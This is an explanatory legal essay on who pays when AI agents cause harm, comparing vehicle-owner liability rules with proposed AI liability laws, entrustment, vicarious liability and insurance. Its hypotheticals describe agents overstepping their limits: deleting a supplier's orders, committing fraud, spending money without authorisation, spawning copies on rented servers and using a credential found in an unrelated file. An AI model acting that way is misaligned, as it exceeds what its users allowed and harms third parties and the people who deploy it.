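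Unlimited owner liability was especially expensive for car rental companies. In 2000 a Budget customer ran a red light in Manhattan and hit a van, sending it into a crosswalk, where it paralysed a pedestrian, Ethan Ruby. A jury awarded him $24.5 million, which a judge reduced to $20.3 million, according to Auto Rental News. Under New York law, Budget was liable for its customer's driving because it owned the car.

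Congress ended that liability in 2005 with the Graves Amendment, codified as the U.S. Code's *Rented or leased motor vehicle safety and responsibility*. States may not make a company in the business of renting or leasing vehicles pay for a customer's accident "by reason of being the owner". The protection applies only if the company was not negligent and committed no criminal wrongdoing.

If Ruby's accident had happened after the amendment, he would have had to show that Budget itself was careless, for example by renting to a visibly drunk customer or neglecting the brakes. *Osborn*, which Hertz won, suggests this can be hard when the customer arrives sober and has a valid licence. Unless the driver had enough insurance, the amendment put victims of rental drivers back in the position of New York's victims before 1924.

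The amendment also lets states keep requiring rental companies to carry insurance. New York's highest court limited that permission in *Second Child v Edge Auto, Inc.* (2026). A company whose employee had sideswiped a car in a rented truck wanted the rental firm's insurance to pay first, up to the state's minimum. The court held that New York may require the firm to have a minimum amount of insurance but may not require that insurance to cover the renter's liability first. Judge Singas reasoned for the majority that the state could otherwise bring back owner liability as an insurance rule. Chief Judge Wilson, dissenting, thought Congress had deliberately left this kind of insurance law to the states. The court refused in June to reconsider, according to CCJ's *NY truck rental decision bolsters rental agencies vs. liability claims*.

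### Who wins exemptions

Supporters of the Graves Amendment told Congress that such lawsuits cost consumers more than $100 million a year and drove small firms out of business. Representative Graves objected that New York made rental companies liable "just because they own the car". That objection applies equally to the teacher, but the amendment doesn't protect her. It removed only rental companies' liability as owners, so a New Yorker who lends her car to a friend for free still has unlimited liability.

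Exempting rental companies from owner liability is odd if the purpose of that liability is to find someone who can insure, because a rental company can buy insurance in bulk and spread the cost across all its customers. Supporters of the exemption reasonably argue that careful customers would otherwise end up paying for reckless ones, and that a company can't supervise its customers' driving. But a private owner who lends a car to a neighbour can't supervise the driving either.

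Political organisation explains the difference better than legal principle does. Rental companies pay these claims every year and know how much a change in the law would save them, while the people who will be injured next year don't yet know it. When a congressman tried to repeal the amendment in 2010, a coalition led by the Truck Renting and Leasing Association defeated the attempt, according to Automotive Fleet (2010). Florida followed a similar pattern. In 2018 its Supreme Court held that a multi-terrain loader, a tracked digging machine, was a dangerous instrumentality. The law firm Carlton Fields describes a bill that responded to the ruling by exempting companies that lease such equipment. Florida also protects car dealers who lend customers a replacement car during repairs, unless the dealer was negligent.

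California's legislature settled the latest of these disputes in 2026. Turo, a platform through which people rent out their own cars, had to assume the car owner's liability but did not get the owner's $15,000 cap. It sponsored a bill to extend the cap to platforms, telling legislators that it had paid more than $4 million since 2020 to settle owner-liability claims. The Consumer Attorneys of California replied that many of the owners were "undercapitalized" and that the claims usually involved death or catastrophic injury. The Assembly committee admitted that it had no data on how often or how severely shared cars crashed.

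The final law, signed in September, replaced the unlimited liability with amounts set in the platform's agreement. According to CalMatters' *AB 2361* (2026), these must be at least $250,000 for one injured person, $500,000 for everyone injured and $100,000 for property. Turo got a cap, but the minimum for one person is more than sixteen times what it had asked for. Organised opponents can evidently change a bill even when neither side has figures. A company that rents out AI agents would have the same reasons as Turo to ask for a cap.

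### The family purpose doctrine

Some states without an owner statute, such as Georgia and Tennessee, have a narrower, judge-made rule called the family purpose doctrine. It makes a person who keeps a car for the household's use liable when a family member drives it carelessly with permission. Courts justified this by treating the family's pleasure as the owner's business, which made a son driving to a dance something like his father's employee.

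That is a fiction, but it let judges hold a parent with money or insurance liable without asking whether the parent knew of anything wrong with the child's driving. The doctrine usually doesn't cover a car lent to a friend, and the claimant must still prove that the driver was careless.

### Germany's keeper liability

Under section 7 of Germany's Road Traffic Act (*Straßenverkehrsgesetz*, StVG), a vehicle's keeper must pay when its operation kills or injures someone or damages property, even if nobody drove badly. The keeper is the person who runs the vehicle for their own purposes and at their own expense and decides how it is used. This is usually the owner, but it can be someone with a long lease.

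If the teacher's neighbour had fainted at the wheel without warning, the cyclist would probably get nothing from either of them in California, New York or Florida. In Germany the teacher would still have to pay, as the car's keeper. Force majeure would excuse her, but German courts limit it to extraordinary external events, which do not include a driver's illness or a burst tyre. The cyclist's own carelessness could reduce the award.

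A keeper is normally not liable for someone who takes the vehicle without his knowledge and consent. He remains liable if his own fault made the taking possible, for instance if he left the key in the ignition. The law is less settled in American courts, which disagree about stolen cars.

Germany limits this liability too, but at a much higher level. Section 12 caps liability for one accident at €5 million for deaths and injuries and €1 million for property, and doubles both caps when an automated driving function caused the harm. A claimant who can prove fault may sue for more under the general law, much as an American claimant uses entrustment to recover more than a cap allows. Keepers must have liability insurance, and the victim can claim directly from the insurer.

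### Britain's insurers and self-driving cars

Britain kept its fault-based rules for human drivers and wrote separate ones for vehicles that drive themselves. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer pays the people who are hurt, including the person inside. The injured people don't have to prove that anyone was careless or that the software was defective. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer.

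The user still has some duties under the Act. A person in charge cannot claim for his own injuries if the accident was wholly his fault for letting the car drive itself when it was not appropriate. If the accident happened because the policyholder made a forbidden change to the software, or failed to install an update that he should have known was critical to safety, the insurer may refuse to pay him. The insurer must still pay an injured stranger, but may then recover the money from the policyholder.

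The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 adds an approval system under which the government may authorise a vehicle as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without a human watching it. A company, usually the manufacturer or the software developer, must take responsibility for how it drives. While the system is on, the person in the driving seat cannot be prosecuted for most driving offences, such as speeding, but must take over when the car properly signals them to. If nobody in the vehicle is responsible for taking over, a licensed operator must oversee the journey. The government plans to bring the Act fully into force in the second half of 2027.

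This protection is mainly against prosecution, while the 2018 Act settles who compensates a victim. Together, the two laws move blame for the driving towards the company behind the software and let the victim claim from an insurer immediately.

### When no human drives

Suppose the teacher's car is on its way to collect her, with nobody inside, when it runs the red light and hits the cyclist.

| Rule | Must the cyclist prove a human was careless? | What the rule depends on |
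|---|---|---|
| California and New York owner statutes | Yes | Negligence by a "person" using or operating the car |
| Florida's doctrine | Probably | Negligent operation by someone the owner authorised |
| Negligent entrustment | Yes | A careless handover, and in many courts a careless recipient |
| German keeper liability | No | Harm from the vehicle's operation |
| Britain's 2018 Act | No | An accident caused by an insured vehicle driving itself |

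In the United States, the cyclist could argue that the teacher was "using" the car when she summoned it, but would then have to show that summoning it was negligent, as in an ordinary negligence claim. If the owner statutes were extended unchanged to AI agents, the supplier would no longer have to prove what the importer knew, but would still have to show that someone had used the agent negligently.

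The German design adapts most easily because it never depended on the quality of the driving. Removing the driver changes the size of the liability cap but not the basis of the claim. But a keeper who did everything right pays first for a developer's mistake, either directly or through his premiums, and his insurer must then prove a case against the developer. The British design has the same problem of recovery, but a responsible company is named in advance and the user is not the first person sued. It is also more complicated, because a victim benefits only if the government has classed the vehicle as self-driving, and the parties may dispute whether the vehicle or another road user "caused" the accident.

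Both designs also rely on number plates and compulsory insurance. A cyclist who remembers the plate can find the insurer, but a company attacked by an unknown AI agent may have no way to find out who deployed it. Lawmakers who borrow from these rules for AI would have to create a register and require insurance, or accept that some victims will have a valid claim but be unable to identify the person who owes them compensation. They would also have to cover more kinds of loss. Keeper liability covers harm to people and things, so the supplier would again have to argue that its deleted orders count as things.

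## Owner-liability rules written or proposed for AI

An Ohio bill would go further than the American vehicle statutes. Read literally, the bill would make the owner or user of an AI system liable for harm the system causes even if nobody used it carelessly. Most other AI proposals would either require some form of fault before holding deployers liable or make developers liable instead.

### Ohio House Bill 469

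Representative Claggett introduced the Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* in September 2025, mainly to stop anyone from treating AI as a person. Under the bill, an AI system could not marry, own property, run a company or bear liability. Section 1357.06 would therefore make any "direct or indirect harm" from the system's operation, output or recommendation "the responsibility of the owner or user who directed or employed the AI", whether that person used it as intended or misused it.

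The section doesn't mention fault, permission or an underlying wrong, and it covers more than physical harm. On its face, the supplier would only have to prove that the importer's agent caused the supplier to lose a week of sales.

A court might not read section 1357.06 as making owners pay for every harm. Section 1357.07 requires owners to keep proper oversight of systems that could affect people's welfare, property or safety, and provides that failing to guard against foreseeable risk "may constitute negligence". If owners already had to pay for every harm, few victims would need to prove negligence, and courts try to avoid readings that make a clause redundant. The bill also uses "responsibility" for owners but "liable" for developers. The importer could argue that section 1357.06 means only that a human must answer for the agent under ordinary law. *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (Strohacker,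 2025), written for the legislature's research office, favours the supplier. It summarises the bill as holding users liable for harm caused by the AI system, without mentioning fault, but it doesn't bind a court.

The definition of "owner" causes more trouble. It covers anyone who "creates, controls, deploys, operates, or otherwise exercises authority over" an AI system, including both the importer and the developer. But under a separate rule in the bill, developers and manufacturers may be liable for defects, and a user's misuse alone doesn't make them liable. Grammatically, the words "who directed or employed the AI" could describe both owners and users, or only users. On the first reading, which is more sensible, a developer that merely built the agent avoids the broad rule. On the second, the developer is responsible for everything, which makes the rule about defects pointless.

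The word "user" is also broad. The importer's clerk directed the agent, so he might personally owe the supplier's whole loss. A customer who typed a request to an airline's booking assistant might likewise be personally liable for all of the loss it caused. The definition of AI covers any software that can simulate "learning or problem solving", which probably includes a satnav.

The bill has no cap on liability, no insurance requirement and no rule for dividing a loss between an owner and a user. It would let a victim pursue a parent company that had deliberately left its AI subsidiary without enough money. It defines "emergent properties" as behaviour that an AI's creators did not program or anticipate, but Strohacker notes that the term appears nowhere else in the bill.

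The bill is unlikely to become law in this form. It was still in a House committee in late November 2026, according to the Ohio General Assembly's *Declare A.I. systems nonsentient; prohibit legal personhood*, and it will lapse unless it passes before the legislature's two-year term ends in December.

Missouri's AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act, a 2025 bill, has very similar clauses on personhood and owners' responsibility, and does not appear to have passed either. Idaho, North Dakota and Utah have laws that deny AI legal personhood but don't make owners pay for what it does. California's AB 316 is in force, but it only removes a defence.

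### Europe's operator proposal

The European Parliament drafted a more careful version in October 2020, when it asked the European Commission to propose a regulation on liability for AI. The draft used "operator" instead of "owner" and defined two kinds. A frontend operator has some control over the risk of running the system and benefits from its operation, like the importer. A backend operator continuously shapes the technology and supplies data and support, like a developer that hosts an agent.

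The draft would have made operators of high-risk systems strictly liable, with force majeure as the main defence. It capped compensation at €2 million for death or injury, and at €1 million for property damage or for serious non-physical harm that caused a provable economic loss. If several victims' claims from one operation together exceeded a cap, each victim would have received a proportionate share. The draft also required operators of these systems to carry insurance.

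For all other systems, probably including the importer's, the draft kept liability based on fault but reversed the burden of proof, so the importer would have had to show that he chose a suitable system for the task, put it into operation properly, monitored it and installed the available updates. This is very close to negligent entrustment, except that the supplier would not have had to find out what the importer knew. The importer would still have had to pay if an outsider had tampered with the agent and either could not be traced or had no money.

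In September 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive instead of adopting this plan. The directive would have kept fault-based liability, but it would also have helped claimants obtain evidence and, in some cases, presumed that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and it did so later that year. The EU's revised product liability rules remain, but they apply mainly to manufacturers, so a deployer's liability to a stranger depends mostly on each country's law.

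### The federal debate

In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent defended the White House's preference for lawsuits by telling Congress that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate", according to Stanciuc. AI executives signed safety commitments at the White House that month. President Trump called the commitments "morally binding", according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), and that wording suggests that a victim couldn't enforce them in court.

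The administration's position leaves open whether the developer or the deployer pays. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) lists David Sacks, a former White House adviser, among those who want developers to be financially responsible for safety. But in May, Sacks said a developer isn't "in a position to know exactly how their product is being used", and pointed out that Microsoft isn't liable when a money launderer uses Excel (De Vynck, *Who takes responsibility for AI?*, Washington Post, July 2026).

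Sacks's two positions are consistent if developers are liable for defects and users for misuse. An open-ended agent can cause harm that fits neither category if its user gave it a harmless goal and the victim can't prove a defect.

The bills in Congress mostly put the heavier burden on developers. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, would amend the federal computer-crime statute to cover hacking by AI agents. According to *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Chinese-language news report, an operator would face civil and criminal liability if it knew that the agent would recklessly cause hacking damage. A developer would face both for failing to install reasonable safeguards if it knew, or *should have known*, that its agent could hack.

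The half that covers operators is a kind of entrustment rule with the strictest knowledge test. In states where it is enough that the defendant should have known, a claimant would often do better with the existing tort. The rule would not help the supplier at all unless the deletion counted as hacking.

In October, Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act. According to Stanciuc, it would make developers pay for harm caused by their agents even if they had taken reasonable care. This is liability without fault, but it falls on the company that built the agent rather than on the agent's owner. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, describes the draft's aim as making it easier for third parties to sue developers. Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor, urged the same approach at a Senate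 hearing in September and warned that hacking laws may be hard to use because they require proof of human intent.

The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would apply product liability to AI systems. Deployers would be liable for unauthorised modifications or misuse, but could ask a court to dismiss them from a case if the developer was available and solvent, according to The National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025). A 2026 draft from Senator Blackburn's office also covers deployers who substantially modify a system or intentionally misuse it. An importer who ran an unmodified agent on ordinary orders would face little risk of liability under either proposal.

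No federal bill appears to have passed, but a federal law could affect a state rule like Ohio's. A "light-touch" framework described by The Fulcrum would set one national AI standard, let states keep enforcing laws that protect consumers and public safety, and discourage "open-ended" liability. An owner facing a no-fault claim would argue that such liability is open-ended. The AI LEAD Act would override state law only where the two conflict, and would let states give stronger protection, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act*.

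### The harm that reasonable care leaves behind

Gabriel Weil, the law professor who warned that agents could do things for which nobody is liable, gave the Washington Post the example of a business owner who tells an AI agent to grow her company's profits. The agent then commits fraud. If she chose a well-tested agent, limited its permissions and had no warning, negligence and entrustment claims against her would probably both fail. The cheated customers would then bear the loss even though the fraud raised her profits, so an owner-liability rule suits this case well.

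In the October 2026 article *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Donald Hawthorne, a lawyer at Carter Ledyard, asks more generally whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care in using agents can't eliminate the risk to third parties.

The importer's approval step shows how large that remaining risk might be. A careful clerk cut the yearly chance of a $200,000 loss from 2% to 0.2%. If no further precaution is worth its cost, the importer has done everything negligence law requires, and his neighbours on the ordering site must bear the remaining expected loss of $400 a year.

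It also gives him no reason to consider whether to run the agent at all. Suppose the agent saves him $300 a year after he has paid for the clerk, and doing the work by hand would put nobody else at risk. He keeps the $300, the other firms bear $400 in expected losses, and everyone together is $100 worse off. Under owner liability he would expect to pay the $400 himself, so he would switch the agent off. If it saved him $5,000, he would keep it running and compensate the occasional victim. The economist Steven Shavell made this argument about activities in general in 1980. It seems especially relevant to software so cheap to run that a deployer may start fifty copies where one would do.

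An owner rule also removes the incentive to avoid learning about an agent's risks. If the importer has to pay for the deletion regardless of what he knew, the $500 for the trial and the block is worth spending in every state, and the test record can't make him liable when he otherwise wouldn't be.

TidBITS's *People and Companies Should Be Legally Liable for Their AI Agents* quotes the security technologist Bruce Schneier, who compares agents with employees and says they are "agents of the person or organization that deploys them". He argues that if companies could escape liability by blaming faulty AI, they would have a reason to replace human staff with it. That incentive already exists in a weaker form. The importer must pay for his clerk's careless deletions even if he did nothing wrong, but if he replaces the clerk with software, the supplier may have to prove that the importer was careless.

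### Why the owner may be the wrong person to pay

According to De Vynck, Weil would put ultimate liability on the technology's designers rather than the business owner, because the people who best understand its risks work at the companies that design it. The owner in his example can narrow the agent's permissions, but she can't retrain it to stop committing fraud. Holding her liable for the fraud would make her more careful about using agents, but it wouldn't directly make the next version less likely to commit fraud.

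The usual reply is that the owner could pay the victims and then recover the money from the developer, as an insurer can under Britain's law on self-driving cars, but standard contracts may prevent that. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, has published a model state bill, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), that would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm. In a summary of the bill, the institute complains that developers use contracts to push responsibility onto smaller firms that can barely test or fix the underlying model. A rule that made owners liable would make such terms more valuable to developers. If lawmakers want the owner to pay victims first without bearing the final loss, they probably have to stop developers from using contracts to block her claim against them.

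Another difficulty is that no liability rule can make an owner pay money he doesn't have. A hobbyist with $2,000 in savings can't pay a $200,000 judgment, and he has little reason to worry about the $198,000 he will never pay. LawAI, a think tank that studies law and AI, warns that victims go uncompensated if they can sue only a small, hostile actor with limited funds. It would direct liability towards those most able to protect and compensate victims, which means developers and some deployers. Those deployers would include a bank that runs thousands of agents but not a tennis club's treasurer.

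Owner liability could also stop people from using agents that do more good than harm. A deployer pays for the losses his agent causes but doesn't get all the benefits, such as a patient's gain when a clinic answers sooner. Pearson has this concern about ordinary users. Industry lobbyists similarly argue that strict liability would make innovation hard or impossible for AI companies. They are surely overstating it, since strict liability for defective products hasn't stopped manufacturing. Deven Desai, the law professor who wrote with Mark Riedl on agency law, disagrees with the lobbyists and argues in *'Strict liability'* that strict liability would move the risk from the public to the companies seeking fortunes from AI.

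These objections are strongest against a rule that holds only the deployer liable and covers every hobbyist. They are much weaker against a rule that covers only businesses, makes the deployer pay first, requires insurance and preserves a claim against the developer.

### Who the owner is

Title settles most arguments about cars, but it is a poor guide to agents. The importer rents his agent by subscription, the developer owns the model, and a cloud company owns the computers. The German test for a vehicle's keeper fits better: whoever runs the agent for their own purposes, pays for it and decides what it may do. The two tests give different answers:

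| Situation | Ohio bill's "owner" | Keeper-style test |
|---|---|---|
| The importer subscribes to a hosted agent | The importer, and arguably the developer | The importer |
| A hobbyist downloads an open-weight model and runs it | The hobbyist, and arguably the developer | The hobbyist |
| An agent starts fifty helpers on a server it rented | The importer, if he still has authority over them | The importer, if the rule covers copies his agent starts |
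| A customer instructs an airline's assistant | The airline, though the customer may be liable as a "user" | The airline |
| A thief runs the importer's agent with a stolen password | Both of them, probably | The thief, and the importer if his carelessness let the thief in |

The copies an agent starts need a separate rule, so that the deployer doesn't benefit from losing control of them. A statute could make the deployer the keeper of each copy until someone else knowingly takes it over.

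An open-weight developer would usually not be liable under a keeper rule, because it neither runs the downloaded copy nor profits from each use. Some victims could then sue only the hobbyist who ran the copy. This gap is the best argument for putting developers' liability in a separate law, rather than defining "owner" so broadly that it includes everyone.

### What counts as permission

The teacher permitted a person, her neighbour, to drive. An owner statute could apply in the same way when the importer lets a clerk run his agent. When the agent acts alone, "permission" might refer to the instruction, the login or the particular deletion.

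The consent that makes a deployer liable should be the decision to run the agent, not permission for the harmful act itself, such as a deletion. If the victim had to show that the deployer permitted the act, the deployer would escape liability in almost every case where an agent exceeded its instructions, and those are the cases for which people want the rule. Florida's approach to cars is more useful, since an owner who consents to the drive is liable wherever the driver goes.

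That rule would settle the PocketOS problem, in which a coding agent found a token in an unrelated file. If the token had opened another company's database, that company wouldn't have to prove that PocketOS had meant the agent to have it. The rule would also make the deployer pay for some very surprising events, so a lawmaker might exclude hijackings that reasonable security could not have prevented. The European Parliament's draft was harsher on operators, because it made them pay whenever the hijacker couldn't be found.

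### Finding an anonymous deployer

Two federal bills relate to tracing an unknown agent to its deployer. Senator Mark Warner formally introduced the AI AGENT Act in July 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. The bill accompanies a plan for a federal registry of trusted agents, according to CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says* (2026). Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler have a bill on standards for identifying agents and whoever is behind them, according to Sabin's *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents* (2026).

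A registry would help most with agents that do business, because a shop could refuse to deal with an unregistered one. It would help least against attacks, because exploiting a security flaw doesn't require a certificate, and someone running an open-weight model at home can simply not register.

For hosted agents, the developer's account records could often identify who ran the agent, much as a number plate helps identify a driver. A victim can already ask a court to order a company to disclose a customer's identity, but the victim must know which company to ask, and the order may not help if the customer used a false name and a prepaid card. A statute could make a host pay if it kept no usable record of who ran the agent. Britain's Motor Insurers' Bureau offers a model for the remaining cases. Motor insurers fund it, and it compensates victims of uninsured and untraced drivers. An equivalent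 for AI would need enough paying members to cover harm caused by people who never join.

### Whether caps make sense

A cap makes a loss easier to insure and spares a private owner from ruin, but it can undo the main argument for the rule. In the importer's case, California's $15,000 vehicle cap would cut his expected payment from $400 a year to $30 (0.2% of $15,000). It would again be worth his while to run an agent that saves him $300, and his neighbours would still bear $370 of the expected loss.

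Caps on vehicle owners' liability are also based on long experience of what crashes cost. An agent that drafts invoices and one with administrator access to a hospital's network could run on the same model at the same price, so the same cap for both would be arbitrary. A cap that rose with the agent's permissions would make more sense. It would give deployers a reason to remove permissions they don't need, although somebody would have to check what the agent could actually access.

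Any cap should exempt negligence claims, as the vehicle statutes do. The supplier could then collect the capped amount quickly and seek the rest by proving what the importer knew.

### Whether insurers will cover it

Some insurers, by contrast, have been limiting their cover for AI. Since January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, has offered optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. One of them, form CG 40 47, removes cover for injury, property damage and certain other wrongs, such as defamation, that arise out of generative AI. This exclusion probably applies to a model that writes commands for an agent to carry out. For policies that cover directors and professional services, the insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a broader exclusion that applies to almost any use of AI.

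The importer might be uninsured even without these exclusions. The standard general liability form does not treat electronic data as tangible property, so it would not normally cover the loss of the supplier's deleted orders. A cyber or professional liability policy might cover it, depending on its wording.

Some insurers offer specialist cover for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018 under the name aiSure. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian company, began offering a policy backed by Lloyd's underwriters for claims over AI that performs worse than expected. The same year, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company launched a standard for AI agents, with audits and insurance tied to it. These products are better suited to firms that can submit an agent for testing than to hobbyists.

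In the trade-press article *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?*, Douglas identifies foreseeability and causation as the legal questions that make rogue agents difficult for insurers. An owner rule would remove most of the argument about foreseeability, since the policy would have to pay whether or not anyone could have expected the loss, but it would not address the risk of copies of an agent failing together.

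Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 firms, each with a 0.2% yearly chance of a $200,000 loss. It expects 20 claims a year, totaling $4 million. If all the firms use the same model and a bad update causes that loss at a tenth of them, the insurer faces 1,000 claims and owes $200 million. Car crashes rarely share a single cause like this. An insurer could limit the number of customers on any one model, buy reinsurance, or refuse to cover updates it hasn't tested.

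If insurers won't sell enough cover, compulsory insurance effectively bans anyone without large reserves from deploying an agent. That might be acceptable for agents that control a power station. For an importer's ordering agent, a legislature would do better to start with businesses and high-risk permissions, then extend the requirement once insurers have some claims data to price it.

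## Choosing between entrustment and other claims against the deployer

An owner-liability rule for AI agents would need new legislation. Until then, the supplier has to choose among existing claims, though it can usually plead more than one. A court would have to extend several of these claims to cover software. The table compares six, assuming that the importer knew his agent had already made one bad deletion.

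| Claim | What the supplier must prove | Who may have to pay | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligent entrustment | The importer gave the login to a recipient he knew, or should have known, was unfit | The importer | Software is not "a third person" |
| Ordinary negligence | Running this agent with this login was careless | The importer | The court may find no duty to prevent lost sales |
| Respondeat superior | An employee did wrong while doing the importer's work | The importer, however careful he was | Software is not an employee |
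| Negligent hiring or supervision | The importer chose or supervised a worker carelessly | The importer | Software is not a worker |
| Animal keeper's liability | The importer kept an animal with a dangerous trait he knew about | The importer | Software is not an animal |
| Product liability | The agent was defective | The developer and anyone who sold the agent | The importer sold nothing |

### Treating the agent as an employee

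*Respondeat superior* ("let the master answer"), the usual form of vicarious liability, makes employers pay for wrongs their employees commit in the course of their work. This is why the importer must pay for his clerk's careless deletions. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, would make the importer pay for his software's deletions on the same basis.

In *AI Entities as AI Agents* (2020), Lior argues that an AI can never pay for the harm it causes and that its victims can do little to protect themselves. The person who controls it, whom she calls the principal, can select it carefully, monitor it, insure against accidents and decide how much to use it. In *Holding AI Accountable* (2024), she identifies the principal as whoever had the most power to affect the AI's actions through monitoring, supervision and guidance. Early in an AI's development, this will often be the developer.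 As AI use spreads, it is more likely to be the owner or operator. If there are several principals, the victim could collect the whole loss from any one of them.

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of English legal experts, rejected vicarious liability for an AI's own acts in a statement finalised in July 2026. According to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability UKJT publishes its final statement*, the group started from the fact that an AI has no legal personhood and so cannot itself be liable. An employer may still have to pay when an employee misuses AI. The statement is not law, but English judges have adopted the group's earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts, according to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified*.

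Ramakrishnan has a different objection, which would apply even if a court accepted software as an employee. Suppose a user sends an agent online to buy party supplies, and the agent starts an unrelated exchange with a stranger and defrauds him. Employers aren't liable for an employee's "independent course of conduct" that serves none of their purposes. Lying to a balloon seller to get a discount would have been part of the shopping, but defrauding the stranger was not, and Ramakrishnan thinks holding the user liable for it would badly strain the doctrine.

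Lior replies that an AI cannot act outside the scope of its job, because people create it only to carry out tasks: "They have no frolics to engage in; they have no detours to take." Her earlier article calls AI systems "mono-purpose", which was easier to accept in 2020 than it is for an agent with a browser, a mailbox and a payment card. A better argument for her conclusion is that the AI's victim has nobody else to sue, whereas someone hit by a delivery driver who was visiting a friend can at least sue the driver.

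Vicarious liability could, however, cover an agent that commits fraud to keep its user's business profitable, and Ramakrishnan accepts that this is an advantage over negligence. It still wouldn't help the supplier whose records an agent deleted by mistake.

### Yao's framework for agents that depart from the task

In *Acting with AI*, Yiheng Yao of Stanford proposes using the agent's log to decide whether it was still doing its job. He borrows from Michael Bratman, a philosopher who explains joint action through plans that fit together. Yao uses this theory to decide which existing legal rules suit three types of interaction:

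- In pure tool use, a person controls each step, as with a search engine, and ordinary product rules apply.
- In collaborative planning, the person may set a goal and leave the steps to the agent. Yao compares this to hiring an independent contractor, whose client usually isn't liable for the contractor's methods. Alternatively, the agent may give advice that the person carries out. Yao then applies rules from professional malpractice, so a lawyer who files invented cases without checking them is at fault, but the developer may share the blame if its product hid the uncertainty.
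- In autonomous drift, the agent pursues an aim that nobody gave it.

Yao applies the employment-law distinction between a detour and a frolic to agents that drift from their task. A delivery driver who stops for coffee is on a detour, and his employer is still liable for his driving. If he spends the afternoon visiting a friend in another city, he is on a frolic, and his employer is not liable. Yao treats a drifting agent as being on a frolic. The user's vicarious liability ends, and the developer becomes strictly liable for designing a system that could abandon its task without checking with anyone.

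A court would classify the harmful step, not the whole incident, by looking for four things in the log:

- a goal set by a human
- a chain of subgoals or tool calls connecting that goal to the harmful step
- permission for the step
- confirmation from the user, if the step was high-risk

In one of Yao's examples, a man asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. He hadn't authorised the payment, but it was a means to his goal, so Yao applies the contractor comparison. The importer's agent would be in the same category if it broke into a haulage company's server to find a delivery date. It would be drifting if it used the importer's computers to mine cryptocurrency.

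Both comparisons favour the importer, perhaps too much. Yao would give users less protection if they had knowingly granted very broad powers or ignored warning signs. Section 411 of the Second Restatement supports this, since it can make a client liable for carelessly choosing an incompetent contractor. The frolic comparison is more troubling because it gives a deployer more protection the further his agent strays. A court should therefore still let the victim prove that the deployer had seen the agent stray before.

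Yao also proposes a "Reasonable Agent" standard of care for developers. An agent would have to:

- describe any high-risk act and get confirmation before doing it, if the act is irreversible, affects third parties, involves significant money or has legal consequences
- show its sources and how uncertain its advice is
- check periodically that it is still pursuing the user's goal
- keep records that reveal tampering

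If the records were missing or selective, a court could draw an inference against whoever controlled the logging. A user who knowingly switched the agent to autonomous mode could bear more of the blame, but the developer would still bear some. The standard is easier for a jury to apply than a general test of whether a model behaved reasonably, because most of these features either exist or don't. It would also help the supplier show what the importer gave up if he switched a feature off.

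### Treating the agent as a bad hire

Negligent hiring and supervision claims concern the employer's own carelessness in choosing, training, supervising or keeping a worker, so they can cover acts outside the worker's job. In *Ponticas v. K.M.S. Investments* (1983), the manager of a Minnesota apartment building used his passkey to enter a tenant's home and raped her. The state's Supreme Court upheld a verdict against his employer, which had hired him without finding out about his criminal record. The court held that how thoroughly an employer must check a worker depends on the risk the job creates for other people.

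The passkey is a good parallel for a login, and running an AI agent is more like employing someone than lending a car. An employer gives instructions, assigns more work, watches the results and can dismiss the worker, while a car's lender usually does none of this once the borrower has driven away. Courts disagree about whether a lender must take back a car after learning something new, but negligent retention, a form of the same employment claim, covers an employer who keeps a worker after learning that he is dangerous. An importer who left his agent running after its first bad deletion did much the same. New York's decision in the investment-bank case also allowed a supervision claim for purely financial loss.

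Software still isn't a worker, and many states require proof that the employee committed a wrong. Section 213 of the American Law Institute's Second Restatement of Agency (1958) has more helpful wording, covering careless use of "improper persons or instrumentalities" in risky work and "improper or ambiguous orders". Both phrases fit telling an unreliable agent to "sort out the orders". But the section applies to someone who conducts an activity through "servants or other agents", meaning people. A hobbyist working alone may have no such person, though the importer has a clerk.

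### The admission rule

When an employee causes an accident at work, the victim may sue the employer both for vicarious liability and for negligent hiring or entrustment. In many states, the employer can have the hiring and entrustment claims dismissed by admitting that it must pay for whatever the employee did wrong. Courts that follow this admission rule reason that the employer will pay the employee's share anyway, so evidence of a bad record would mainly prejudice the jury.

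The California Supreme Court applied the rule in *Diaz v. Carcamo* (2011). A car collided with a truck, crossed the divider and hit Dawn Diaz's vehicle. The truck driver's employer admitted vicarious liability, but the trial judge let the jury hear about the driver's earlier accidents and how the company had hired him. The jury assigned 45% of the fault to the car's driver, 35% to the employer and 20% to the truck driver. The Supreme Court ordered a new trial because the admission should have ended the hiring claim and limited the employer's liability to the truck driver's share.

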